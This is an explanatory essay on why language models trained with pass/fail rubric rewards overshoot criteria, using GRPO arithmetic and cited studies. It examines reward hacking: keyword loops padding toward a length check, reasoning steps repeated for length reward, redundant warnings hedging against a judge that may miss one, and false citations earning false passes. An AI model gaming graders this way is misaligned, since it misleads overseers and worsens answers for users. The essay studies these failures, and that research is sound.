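# Why language models trained on pass/fail criteria do more than the criteria ask

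## Pass/fail training and what counts as overshooting

In reinforcement learning, one of the later stages in building a language model, the model writes answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the better-scoring ones more likely. In many training runs the grader uses pass/fail criteria, such as whether the answer uses a given word at least five times or warns about a drug interaction. Models trained this way often overshoot, meaning that they add material aimed at a criterion the answer already meets. For example, they repeat the required word far more times than required, add several disclaimers where one would do, supply facts and citations nobody asked for, or announce that they have complied.

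### From verdicts to a reward

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. Its answers are sampled, so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. A round of training starts with a prompt and a group of sampled answers. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew sixteen answers per prompt from the open model Qwen2.5-7B. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a smaller run with eight per prompt.

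A grader then compares each answer with each criterion and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. When a program can check a criterion exactly, the grader is a program called a checker. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) pairs each requirement with a Python function that confirms, for instance, that a response contains at least a given number of pronouns. Such programs can't check most of what makes a medical or scientific answer good, so there the grader is a judge, a second language model that reads the answer and decides whether it passes. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the instructions tell the judge to consider each criterion independently and answer true or false without explanation.

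A rubric, in this kind of training, is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. (The word has a wider use: Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, apply it to any structured set of criteria for levels of performance.) Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write the rubrics from reference answers, seven to twenty items each. The reward for an answer is the weighted share of the criteria that it passes:

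$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is the verdict on that criterion, either 0 or 1. The result is the answer's coverage of the rubric.

Gunjal and colleagues weight each criterion by its label, with 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfall. An invented rubric for a question about taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner could have one criterion of each kind. The answer should advise asking a doctor first (essential), name bleeding as the danger (important), mention paracetamol as an alternative (optional) and avoid misinformation (pitfall). An answer that does everything except mention paracetamol scores 2.6/2.9, or about 0.90. Adding a sentence on paracetamol raises the score to 1. Adding a second sentence on bleeding doesn't change the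 score, because the answer already met that criterion.

Training on a single exact check uses the same formula with one criterion of weight 1. Some developers instead combine several checks into one pass/fail result. In *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), when a prompt asks for at least three bullet points in under 100 words, the answer scores 1 if it follows both instructions and 0 otherwise.

Three of the four criteria in the ibuprofen rubric are presence criteria, which an answer meets by including something. The fourth, the pitfall, is an absence criterion, which an answer meets by leaving something out or avoiding an error. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) counts required facts, disclaimers and formatting as presence criteria, and prohibitions and factual correctness as absence criteria. In the rubrics analysed in the paper, presence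 criteria carried about nine-tenths of the weight.

Papers also differ in how they score faults. Gunjal and colleagues word their pitfall criteria positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so passing one adds to the score. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a criterion with a negative weight describes the bad behaviour, and the judge returns true on finding it. The reward that Mahmoud and colleagues use handles negative weights by giving credit equal to the weight's absolute value whenever the judge finds the fault absent.

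### From rewards to a changed model

The training algorithm in most of this work is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. If $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ in a group of $G$, the answer's advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens (words and word fragments) in that answer, and a negative one lowers it. The algorithm limits the size of each update. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

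Suppose the only criterion is that the word "interview" appear at least five times, and that seven of eight answers pass. The mean reward is 7/8, or 0.875. The spread is the square root of 0.875 × 0.125, about 0.331. Each passing answer therefore gets (1 − 0.875)/0.331, about +0.38, and the failing answer gets (0 − 0.875)/0.331, about −2.65. For pass/fail rewards Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Token Hidden Reward*, give the general form, where $q$ is the share of answers that pass:

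$$A_{\text{pass}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}},\qquad A_{\text{fail}}=-\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

The seven small pushes up and the one large push down sum to zero. The rarer result gets the larger push, so if one answer had passed and seven had failed, the pass would have received +2.65.

*OR Else* (2026) points out that a group's standard deviation can be computed in more than one way, which changes these figures. Dividing the summed squared deviations by seven instead of eight gives a standard deviation of 0.354 and advantages of +0.35 and −2.47. Dividing by the standard deviation at all is debatable, because it enlarges the advantages on prompts where nearly all answers get the same verdict. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mentions a proposal to drop this step, which would leave advantages of +0.125 and −0.875 in the example. When all eight answers pass, every reward equals the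 mean and the model learns nothing from the group, so Deng and colleagues discarded such groups and sampled more. GRPO in this form gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a fiftieth "interview" receives the same +0.38 as the fifth.

### Why write fifty?

This arithmetic gives no extra reward for going past a threshold. *MaXIFE* (2025), a multilingual test of instruction following, gives the full scoring rules for keyword requirements. If the instruction is to use a word exactly three times, four uses score 0.9, and the score drops with the square of the error. If the instruction is "at least", any number from the threshold upwards gets full marks. Under "at least five", then, an answer with five mentions and an answer with fifty both score 1, and in the group of eight both receive +0.38.

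Trained models still write such answers. Pyatkin and colleagues print one from a policy they consider over-optimised. The prompt is a pricing problem about potted flowers, with several requirements for the form of the answer, including that the word "interview" appear at least five times. The answer opens by cycling through a handful of bolded keywords, and it uses "interview" more than five times before it mentions flowers.

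The usual label for overshooting, "reward hacking," fits awkwardly. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while moving away from what the designers wanted the reward to measure. With an exact checker and only one criterion, once five mentions satisfy the criterion, mentions six to fifty don't raise the reward. There are four competing explanations for why models overshoot anyway. The policy may be hedging against a verdict it can't predict. The reward may not penalize excess, so additions that might satisfy another criterion don't lower it. Judges may credit the wrong things. Or the training algorithm may spread credit over everything in a passing answer.

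### The removal test

Telling these explanations apart requires a way to recognise overshooting that doesn't rely on a feeling that an answer is too long. One test is to delete the suspect material, fix the grammar, and check whether any correct verdict changes or the reader loses anything useful. If neither happens, the material was surplus text. If it also addressed a criterion that the rest of the answer already met, it was overshooting. "Addressed" and "aimed at" describe what the text is about and don't imply that the model intended anything.

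The correct verdict is the one an error-free grader would give, which may differ from the training judge's. Suppose an answer contains three clear warnings where one is enough, and a weak judge misses the first but notices the third. Deleting the last two would change that judge's verdict from pass to fail, though the answer would still deserve a pass. Those two warnings are surplus even though they earned reward, but a test that relied on the training judge would not count them as such.

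Deletion also has to apply to whole sets of words. In the answer with fifty mentions, any one mention can be deleted, and so can any forty-five together, but not forty-six. The surplus is therefore a quantity, forty-five mentions, rather than a particular set of them.

Criteria can also interact, which makes the flower answer a less clear example of overshooting than it seems. Its prompt also required at least 972 words and at least six highlighted passages. Cutting the repetitions may bring the answer below the word count, which would change a correct verdict. Strictly speaking, then, much of that answer is a terrible way of meeting a length requirement, and only what exceeds the combined requirements is surplus. A prompt with the keyword requirement and no minimum length would be a much better example.

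### Three things it is not

A false pass is a criterion that the grader credits although the answer does not meet it. Mahmoud and colleagues found many in which the criterion required two things and the grader gave credit for only one. Such an answer falls short of the threshold, whereas an overshooting answer has already met it. One answer can have both problems. For example, it may pile up vague cautions and get credit for a specific warning that none of them contains. Trimming the cautions would not make that answer correct, because the warning would still be missing. Deleting text can also expose false passes, if the deleted text is the evidence that the criterion requires. *MetaRubric* (2026) tests whether the answer keeps its credit after this deletion, which would show that the grader was crediting something else.

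Wordiness is a broader fault than overshooting. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) measures it on prompts that call for brevity, by comparing an answer's length with that of the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient. A long greeting or a digression on the history of aspirin counts against a model on that measure, but it is overshooting only if it addresses some criterion. Surplus text can also be concisely worded. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) defines an answer as verbose if fewer tokens could carry the same meaning. Six concise, true but irrelevant facts about ibuprofen would not be verbose by that definition, because cutting any of them changes the meaning, but they would still fail the removal test because the person asking has no use for them.

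A rubric is somebody's guess at what a good answer contains, and a helpful answer may well go beyond it. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) scored answers to list questions, such as which films feature the actress Gong Li. They gave full marks for completeness at five correct titles because users often want only a few examples, so a sixth title cannot raise that mark. Whether a reader would lose anything without the sixth title depends on who the reader is. Someone choosing a film to watch tonight probably doesn't need it, but someone compiling a filmography does.

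### Hard cases

Instructions for cleaning a bathroom might warn against mixing bleach with ammonia in the first paragraph, then again beside the step where someone would reach for the second bottle. The criterion "warns against mixing bleach and ammonia" is met with either copy alone. But the second copy is worth keeping, because a hurried reader who skips the introduction and starts at the numbered steps would otherwise miss a serious safety warning. A third copy in a closing summary is surplus because it comes after the cleaning is over and protects nobody.

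An automatic version of the test has trouble with this example. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) split an answer into units of about a sentence each and had a judge match them to the rubric's criteria. The method divides one point per criterion equally among the matching sentences, so a lone warning gets the full point and two warnings get half a point each. The judge then sets a threshold for the answer, and sentences below it count as unnecessary. If the two bleach warnings serve no other criterion, they get the same credit, so either both count as necessary or neither does, wherever they appear. A sentence that helps the reader but matches nothing in the rubric gets no credit. Necessity is also hard for models to assess. The judges that Ryu and colleagues considered for training agreed only moderately with stronger models on which sentences were necessary, and rather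 better on which were factually correct.

Citations raise the same difficulty. An answer might cite two independent studies that each support a disputed claim. If either study were removed, the answer would still pass a criterion that asks for a supporting source. Gao and colleagues built a removal test for citations but chose not to require a minimal set, because writers often cite redundant sources for credibility and readers may welcome several, especially for critical claims such as medical advice. Their test counts a citation as irrelevant only if it cannot support the statement alone and the remaining citations support the statement without it. Neither study in the example is irrelevant under this rule, because each supports the claim alone.

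The rule can wrongly mark citations as irrelevant when each source supports only part of a claim. For example, a statement may combine two facts, with two sources that both give the first fact and a third that gives the second. Neither of the first two sources supports the whole statement alone, and either can be removed without harm if the other remains. The rule therefore marks both as irrelevant, although deleting both would leave the first fact unsupported. In *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024) objected to this over-penalising of duplicates and proposed keeping any citation that completes the support when combined with some subset of the others. They did not claim that their version was better in general. They thought the choice between a short list and a full one depends on the situation, and they reported results under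 both rules.

For the disputed claim, a second citation is useful if it is independent of the first. Two separate studies give a doubtful reader more reason to believe the claim than one does, so deleting either weakens the support. Two news articles based on the same press release give hardly more reason than one, so the second is a surplus citation.

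## Recorded cases of repeated keywords, stacked disclaimers and surplus citations

### Repeated keywords

The answer about potted flowers comes from an experiment in which programs decided the whole reward. Pyatkin and colleagues took instructions from a public dataset and added constraints to each, such as a keyword to include or a minimum number of words, with as many as six per prompt in some runs. They drew the constraints from the 25 templates of IFEval, a widely used test of exact instruction following, and from 29 new templates they wrote for training. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts, with sixteen sampled answers to each, and an average run took 2,000 steps and about a day on eight GPUs. The reward added up the verdicts on the separate constraints and did not depend on whether the answer solved the problem or dealt with the request.

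One starting model was the eight-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It had already learned from example answers and from pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives its scores before and after training on constraints. IFBench, introduced in the same paper, has 58 constraints that do not occur in the training data.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
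| IFEval, all constraints | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFEval, keyword constraints only | 79.3 | 95.4 |
| IFEval, length constraints only | 68.6 | 89.3 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 |

The model's score on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to compare a model's answers with those of a reference model, fell by more than a third, while its scores in mathematics and factual knowledge barely changed. The model had kept most of its abilities, but its answers to ordinary requests had become worse. Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate how well each answer served the prompt without its constraints. The policy from before the constraint training was rated higher on both IFEval and IFBench prompts.

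Pass/fail training does not always have this effect. The released version of Tülu 3 started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model) and also went through a pass/fail stage. It scores 34.5 on AlpacaEval, slightly above the starting point. It also gained much less on constraints, scoring 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. The damage therefore seems to come from heavy training on formal constraints rather than from pass/fail rewards themselves, although the two runs also differ in other ways.

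The flower answer shows what heavy training on constraints can lead to. The pricing problem takes only a few lines to solve (a price cut of 19.6 yuan per pot gives a daily profit of 10,404 yuan). Besides the five uses of "interview", the six highlighted passages and the 972 words, the prompt required four other keywords. The printed answer repeats six bolded words, "call, implement, physical, shoulder, interview, interview", until the excerpt ends.

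The loop serves the length requirement. Three rounds come to eighteen words and satisfy everything else, with "interview" six times, all the other keywords and eighteen highlights. Further rounds only bring the answer closer to 972 words. A policy that reached that length this way would go through the loop 162 times and write "interview" 324 times. Padding counts toward the length as much as mathematics does, and a model can probably keep up a six-word loop more reliably than it can write 972 sensible words about a short sum.

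A similar loop has appeared where no keyword was involved. *Chart-RVR* (2025) describes training models to reason about charts, with part of the reward given for reasoning above a certain length. The policy learned to repeat the same reasoning step several times, which still earned the maximum. The researchers responded by giving half of the length reward from 100 tokens and the rest only above a higher threshold, so that the model lengthened its reasoning gradually. They also gave no reward to answers padded with runs of line breaks. This case supports the interpretation that the flower answer was padded for length.

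The flower answer is weak evidence of overshooting on keywords. It is a single printed example, and Pyatkin and colleagues say only that training of this kind can sometimes produce such outputs. Their accuracy scores can't show how common these outputs are, because they don't measure excess. The rise from 79.3 to 95.4 on keyword constraints would be the same whether or not the model overused keywords. Counting keyword uses before and after training, on prompts without a minimum length, would show any overuse.

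### Disclaimers

The longest series of counts shows medical disclaimers becoming rarer. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked seventeen language models 500 medical questions, three times each, in early 2025. The questions came from common web searches and covered symptoms, emergencies, drug safety, mental health and test results. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer if it explicitly said that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. A suggestion to see a doctor did not count.

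The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% among models released in 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The decline is more certain than its rate, because the 2022 figure rests on one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model gave disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers on mental health and 0.3% of its answers on drug safety, so a different mix of questions would have changed the 2022 figure considerably. The 2024 models also varied widely, from 2.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 57.2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. All four 2025 models were close to zero, with GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 giving no disclaimers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet giving them in 1.8% of answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2.1%.

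Sharma and colleagues also report that disclaimers in answers to questions about medical images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models from 2025, gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin photographs. Including those rates, a simple average over the four models is about 10%. Disclaimers on images became rarer at most developers, but the fall was probably smaller than reported.

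A newer and larger count had more mixed results. For *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 answers on mental health from 41 models. They wrote nineteen case descriptions, each in three versions: a clinician describing a patient, a relative describing a loved one, and a person describing themselves. Each model answered five questions about each version, three times per question. A judge found advice to consult a professional in 85% of the answers, and a statement that the model was not a doctor or not qualified in 11%.

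The 11% does not show that disclaimers have become more common again since 2025, because the two studies tested almost none of the same models and Flathers and colleagues asked only about mental health, where Sharma and colleagues had found disclaimers more common than on most other topics. The 11% is also an average across models that varied widely. Twenty-one of the 41 models gave the disclaimer in under 2% of answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus gave it in 91%.

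Flathers and colleagues found no clear pattern by developer or by generation. In answers to people describing themselves, the rate for Alibaba's models rose from 2% (Qwen Flash) to 91% (Qwen 3.5 Plus), then fell to 51% (Qwen 3.7 Plus) and 4% (Qwen 3.8 Max). Over three releases of xAI's Grok, it fell from 56% to 40%. None of the nine Claude models exceeded 5%. Jumps as large as Alibaba's seem more likely to come from particular decisions about training data or system behaviour than from a steady pressure on every model.

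Models advised relatives and patients to consult a professional in 95% of answers, and clinicians in 66%. Some of the advice to clinicians is probably surplus, since a psychiatrist rarely needs to be told to consult a psychiatrist. Some of it will be sensible, such as advice to refer a patient to a specialist, and the count doesn't separate the two. The judge also counted this advice more generously than people did. In a hand-coded sample, the judge found it in 85% of answers and people found it in 74%. The people agreed with one another about this advice only modestly more than chance would predict, though they agreed well on the not-a-doctor statement.

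Neither study measures stacking, because both record only whether an answer contains a disclaimer, not how many. The share of answers with a disclaimer could therefore fall while those that still have one contain several. Many caveats are also useful. Of the 541 answers on generalised anxiety that mentioned a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative that can cause dependence, 539 also warned about dependence, set a time limit or called the drug a poor first choice. Deleting the only such warning from an answer would leave a patient worse informed, so it would not be surplus under the removal test.

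Linking disclaimers to pass/fail training requires following one model through that training. Mahmoud and colleagues come closest to doing this. They trained a model on HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with rubrics, and compared eleven checkpoints on 200 prompts. The answers met a steeply rising share of the presence criteria, which include required safety disclaimers, while the share of absence criteria they met stayed flat. Answers that met more of the safety-disclaimer criteria also tended to make more claims in total, but the correlation was only 0.13.

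This counts criteria met, not disclaimers written. If a model's early answers lacked a warning that the rubric rightly asked for and its later answers include it, the training worked as intended. Overshooting would mean adding a second and third warning to answers that already had one, which a pass rate doesn't measure. The same training does make medical answers much longer (four times as long in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*). These longer answers may contain stacked warnings, but their length alone doesn't show that they do.

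### Citations in training

Training can reward citations directly, as in *DR Tulu*. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to search the web and scientific papers and to write long reports with citations. They first trained it on search sessions and answers from stronger models, then used reinforcement learning with rubrics that another model kept rewriting as the policy changed. The judge could give half marks, so the reward was not strictly pass/fail, but otherwise it worked like the rubric rewards described above.

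For part of the training Shao and colleagues added a separate citation reward. A language model first split the answer into claims. For each claim $c$ with sources attached, a judge read all of those sources together and gave a recall mark $r(c)$ of 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no support. It also gave a precision mark $p(c)$ of 1 if the combined text was relevant to the claim and 0 if it wasn't. The two marks combine into one score per claim:

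$$f(c)=\frac{2\,r(c)\,p(c)}{r(c)+p(c)}$$

A claim without a citation scored 1 if the judge marked it as needing none and 0 otherwise. The citation reward was 0.6 times the average of $f$ over all claims, plus 0.4 times the share of cited sources that the model had retrieved.

If one source supports half of a claim, the claim scores 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. A second source that supplies the missing half raises the score to 1. A third source that repeats the first two leaves it at 1, because the judge assesses all the text together and still rates it relevant and sufficient. Redundant citations therefore neither raise nor lower the reward, but additional claims can raise it. An answer with four claims, one of them unsupported, averages 0.75, and adding four claims that are easy to support would raise the average to 0.875.

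On a test of scientific questions, reinforcement learning raised the model's citation precision by 25.2 points and its citation recall by 20.0 over the earlier fine-tuned model. Shao and colleagues switched off the citation reward after step 650, because it had levelled off and the judge calls were slowing training, and switched it on again from step 3,350 to the end at step 4,000, after citation quality had dropped. When they split one run into a branch with the citation reward and a branch without it, the two performed about equally well, so the rubrics seem to have driven most of the improvement.

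These scores don't show whether the trained model cites more. Precision rises when a model drops bad citations or adds good ones, and recall rises when a better source replaces a poor one. The length of the model's output fell early in training, rose slowly for a long time and then declined again.

In one printed example, the trained model answers a question about how a particular variant of the gene CACNA1A causes disease. It cites one snippet at least four times for nearly the same point, that the disorders linked to this gene are dominantly inherited. Its instructions were to mark the claim itself as the cited text, but it often writes the claim and then restates it in a second sentence marked as the citation. Most of these restatements could be cut without losing information. For instance, one bullet point names three disorders that the gene can cause, and the citation after it lists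 the same three.

The task's evaluation encouraged some of this by giving credit for statements that relate several sources to one another, and Shao and colleagues printed the answer to illustrate that criterion. They did not print the earlier fine-tuned model's answer to the same question, so the example can't show that reinforcement learning introduced the habit.

Counts by training stage exist for other models. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions on US case law, science and medicine to three open models, each saved at four stages of its training. Every saved version answered each question under four different prompts, which gives 3,600 answers per version. The average number of citations per answer was:

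| Model | Base model | After example answers | After preference training | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8B | 0.26 | 0.89 | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| Tülu 3, 70B | 0.24 | 0.91 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| OLMo 2, 13B | 0.09 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 1.31 |

The pass/fail stage, which came last in training the two Tülu models, barely changed the number of citations. The increase came earlier, from imitating example answers and from training on pairs of better and worse answers. This is good evidence that pass/fail training does not make a model cite more as a general side effect. But we can infer little from it about rewards for citing, because Tülu's pass/fail stage rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and following exact constraints, neither of which encourages citation.

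One of Naboulsi's four prompts asked for at least two academic citations, so it happens to test overshooting. Answers averaged 1.48 citations across all versions, but many had none. Those that cited anything averaged about 2.2, close to the minimum. A few answers could still have had long lists, but the average doesn't look like the flower answer.

The accuracy of citations was a much bigger problem than their number. On questions about real but little-known works, the estimated share of answers with a false citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final releases. Most of that rise came with the first stage of training after the base model. Asking for citations raised the share from 34% to 74% in models past the base stage. Unlike a surplus citation, a false one gives the claim no support, so if a grader credits it, the result is a false pass. Naboulsi's verdict on whether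 these citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", because obedience to the prompt alone could explain the same numbers and nobody varied the reward during training.

### Citations in commercial research agents

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) extracted the web addresses from answers to 100 research queries. Commercial research agents cited far more addresses than ordinary models with web search. Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 113.1 per query and OpenAI's averaged 41.2, while the eight ordinary models averaged between 3.0 and 24.3. On a second set of questions, written by experts in 32 fields, GPT-5.1 averaged 46.4 addresses per question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 28.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 10.7.

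Rao and colleagues then tested whether the addresses worked. If one failed and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had no copy of it, they counted it as invented. Google's agent invented 13.3% of its addresses, or about fifteen per query. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight search models, although it cited more than any of them. A system can therefore cite heavily without being careless, but heavy citing doesn't guarantee quality. On the experts' questions, GPT-5.1 cited over four times as much as Gemini and had twice the share of dead links.

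A working link may still fail to support the sentence it follows, so these rates are only a first check. They also don't show how many of the 113 citations were surplus. A long report might contain a hundred claims that each need a source, or thirty claims with four sources apiece. One result hints that some links were unnecessary. When Rao and colleagues gave the models a link-checking tool on a fifth of the experts' questions, GPT-5.1 ended up with 11.1 links per question, Claude with 18.4 and Gemini with 9.7. If GPT-5.1 could support its answers just as well with a quarter of the links, most of its original 46.4 were unnecessary. But the number of links alone can't establish that, since the shorter lists may also have left more claims without support.

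Research agents also make the opposite mistake of citing too little. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces errors in these systems' final reports to the component that introduced them. Its error categories include sentences with no citation and sentences whose citations support only part of what they state. In one system, AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report came from the main agent, which coordinates the others, and most of those involved citations. A report can therefore have redundant sources for one claim and none for the next, and counting its citations would not detect either problem.

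### How far the evidence points to pass/fail training

The keyword experiment has the best design for showing a cause. Pyatkin and colleagues compared the same model before and after training with a reward that consisted of exact checks, so the training caused the worse answers to general requests. Adding a reward for overall quality reversed most of the decline. The evidence for keyword repetition itself is much weaker, because it consists of one answer to a prompt that rewarded padding.

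There is currently no good case for blaming pass/fail rewards for surplus disclaimers. Developers don't publish how they trained the commercial models in the large counts, and Sharma and colleagues say they can't trace the decline in disclaimers to any particular change. The decline is evidence against the general claim that newer models add ever more disclaimers. Pass/fail training could still encourage disclaimers even as their number falls, because developers can easily offset the effect by penalising needless warnings or choosing example answers without them.

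The evidence on citations is better but incomplete. Naboulsi found that the number of citations settled before the pass/fail stage began, but that stage had nothing to do with citing in the models studied. DR Tulu was rewarded for its citations and became more accurate, but we can't tell from its accuracy whether it also began to cite more than it needed. A direct test would be to count citations per claim in the two branches that Shao and colleagues trained, one with the citation reward and one without.

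*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) compares how often policies announce their compliance. One policy trained on a judge's verdicts ended 133 of its test answers with a summary or self-assessment. The policy before training did so in 10 answers, and policies trained with the paper's own reward did so in 15 to 23.

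## The explanation from hedging against an uncertain verdict

If five uses of a required word are enough to pass, fifty earn the same reward. But while the policy is still writing its answer, neither the final count nor the verdict is settled, and extra material may raise the chance of a pass. On the hedging explanation, surplus text guards against failing. It can help if the judge may overlook part of an answer, if the policy's own output varies, or if the policy can't see the rubric.

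### A judge that may overlook a warning

Suppose the only criterion is that an answer about ibuprofen warn of bleeding, and that the judge notices any given warning with probability $q=0.8$. If it notices or misses each warning independently of the others, an answer with $n$ warnings fails only when the judge misses all of them:

$$P(\text{pass})=1-(1-q)^n$$

An answer passes with probability 0.8 if it has one warning, 0.96 if it has two and 0.992 if it has three. The second warning therefore raises the average reward by a fifth, although a reader learns nothing from it.

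Each further warning is worth less than the one before. The $n$th warning matters only if the judge misses all the earlier ones and notices this one, so it raises the chance of a pass by $q(1-q)^{n-1}$. The first four warnings add 0.8, 0.16, 0.032 and 0.0064. If each warning costs $c$, for instance because the reward subtracts something for length, the average reward is highest when the policy adds the $n$th warning as long as

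$$q(1-q)^{n-1}>c$$

The best number of warnings is two when the penalty per warning is 0.05, three when it is 0.01, and five when it is 0.001. The number grows slowly as the penalty falls because each warning is worth only a fifth as much as the previous one.

If warnings carry no penalty, the rule always favors adding another. The left side is above zero for every $n$, so even the hundredth warning raises the chance of a pass, by about $5\times10^{-70}$. The coverage reward described earlier is an example, since it has no term for length. In the ibuprofen rubric, the bleeding criterion carries 0.7 of a total weight of 2.9, or about 0.24, so a second warning would add 0.16 × 0.24, or about 0.04, to the average reward without lowering any other part of it.

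### A word count that varies

A checker that counts words never misses one, so this argument can't explain extra keywords. But the policy samples its text one token at a time and can't go back to adjust the total. Two answers to the same prompt may use "interview" a different number of times, and some may use it fewer than five times even if the average is above five.

A simple model of such counts is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a steady rate. If the average number of uses is $\lambda$ and the criterion requires five, then

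$$P(\text{pass})=1-\sum_{k=0}^{4}\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

A policy that averages exactly five uses passes only 56% of the time. The table shows how the pass rate rises with the average number of uses. The last column gives the share of sixteen-answer groups in which at least one answer fails. Pyatkin and colleagues used groups of this size.

| Average uses | Answers that pass | Groups with a failure |
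|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 90% | 81% |
| 12 | 99.2% | 11.5% |
| 20 | 99.998% | 0.03% |

An average of twelve is therefore a reasonable result of training with an exact checker, even though the requirement is only five. Most individual answers would look like overshooting, but a policy that averaged five would fail almost half the time.

The last column shows where this pressure fades, because a group without a failure provides no training signal in GRPO. At an average of twelve uses, about one group in nine still contains a failure, which pushes the policy away from low counts, but at twenty only about one in 3,700 does. In theory, a higher average is always better if extra words are not penalized. In practice, the training signal becomes very weak somewhere in the teens, so random variation of this kind can't explain fifty uses of a word.

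Real counts may vary more than the Poisson model allows, because words come in bursts. An answer that discusses job interviews may use the word a dozen times, while one that doesn't may barely use it. More variation calls for a larger margin. But if the failures come from answers that drop the requirement altogether, raising the count in the other answers doesn't help.

The policy could also reduce the variation. A policy that reliably wrote a numbered list of six interview questions, each containing the word, would always pass and would exceed the requirement by one. If this kind of hedging causes the extra words, the margin should shrink as models gain better control over their output. It should also be proportionally smaller for large requirements. If 50 uses are required, an average of about 70 passes more than 99% of the time, a margin of 40%.

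Comparing "at least five" with "exactly five" would be a sharper test of the hedging explanation. Under "exactly five", a sixth use is a failure, so a policy that hedges should centre its counts on five. If it still produced twelve uses, the cause would have to be something else, such as a habit of repetition that doesn't respond to the instruction.

### A rubric the policy can't see

In training with rubrics, the judge has the rubric, but the policy normally sees only the prompt. This creates a different kind of uncertainty for the policy, because even a perfectly expressed answer that the judge reads in full can lose marks for leaving out a fact the rubric requires.

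Let $p_i$ be the probability that the rubric contains a criterion for item $i$, and $w_i$ the weight of that criterion. Including the item adds $p_iw_i$ to the expected credit, so it pays to include it whenever

$$p_iw_i>c$$

For the question about ibuprofen and a blood thinner, the policy might also mention kidney disease, alcohol, stomach ulcers, dose limits and a pain-relieving gel. If there are ten such items and each has a one-in-ten chance of being on the rubric, including all ten earns credit for one extra criterion on average. The other nine earn nothing, but if they also lose no credit, the policy scores highest by including every item that might be on the rubric. An added item also seldom breaks a rule, because presence criteria carry most of the weight in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed.

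This makes answers broader rather than more repetitive. A sentence about kidney disease that matches no criterion may be surplus, but it isn't overshooting, because the answer had not already met a criterion about kidneys. Overshooting arises when the policy can't predict a criterion's wording. The criterion might require the answer to recommend a doctor, a pharmacist or the clinic that prescribed the blood thinner, and an answer that recommends all three covers every version. If the actual criterion requires a doctor, that recommendation meets it, and the other two would have been needed only if the wording had been different.

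Training on medical questions has produced the kind of answer this account predicts. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the trained policy scored higher on coverage criteria but lower on physicians' criteria that were held out of training. Its answer to "My baby has a fever" was over 10,000 characters long and failed both physician criteria for that prompt. An answer that long can mention nearly everything a rubric about infant fever might list and still omit or bury what a parent most needs to know.

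A policy could also become long-winded for reasons other than hedging, and stay that way because the reward doesn't penalize length. Hiding the rubric lets the policy gain from covering more points, and without a penalty, nothing limits how many it covers. To test how much hiding the rubric matters, researchers could show it to one policy during training and withhold it from another. If the policy that saw the rubric wrote equally broad answers, uncertainty about the rubric could not be the main cause.

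### Selected and reasoned hedging

Training can produce hedging without the policy representing any of the probabilities above. If answers with two warnings pass more often than answers with one, training makes them more common, just as natural selection can spread thick fur without any animal expecting a cold winter.

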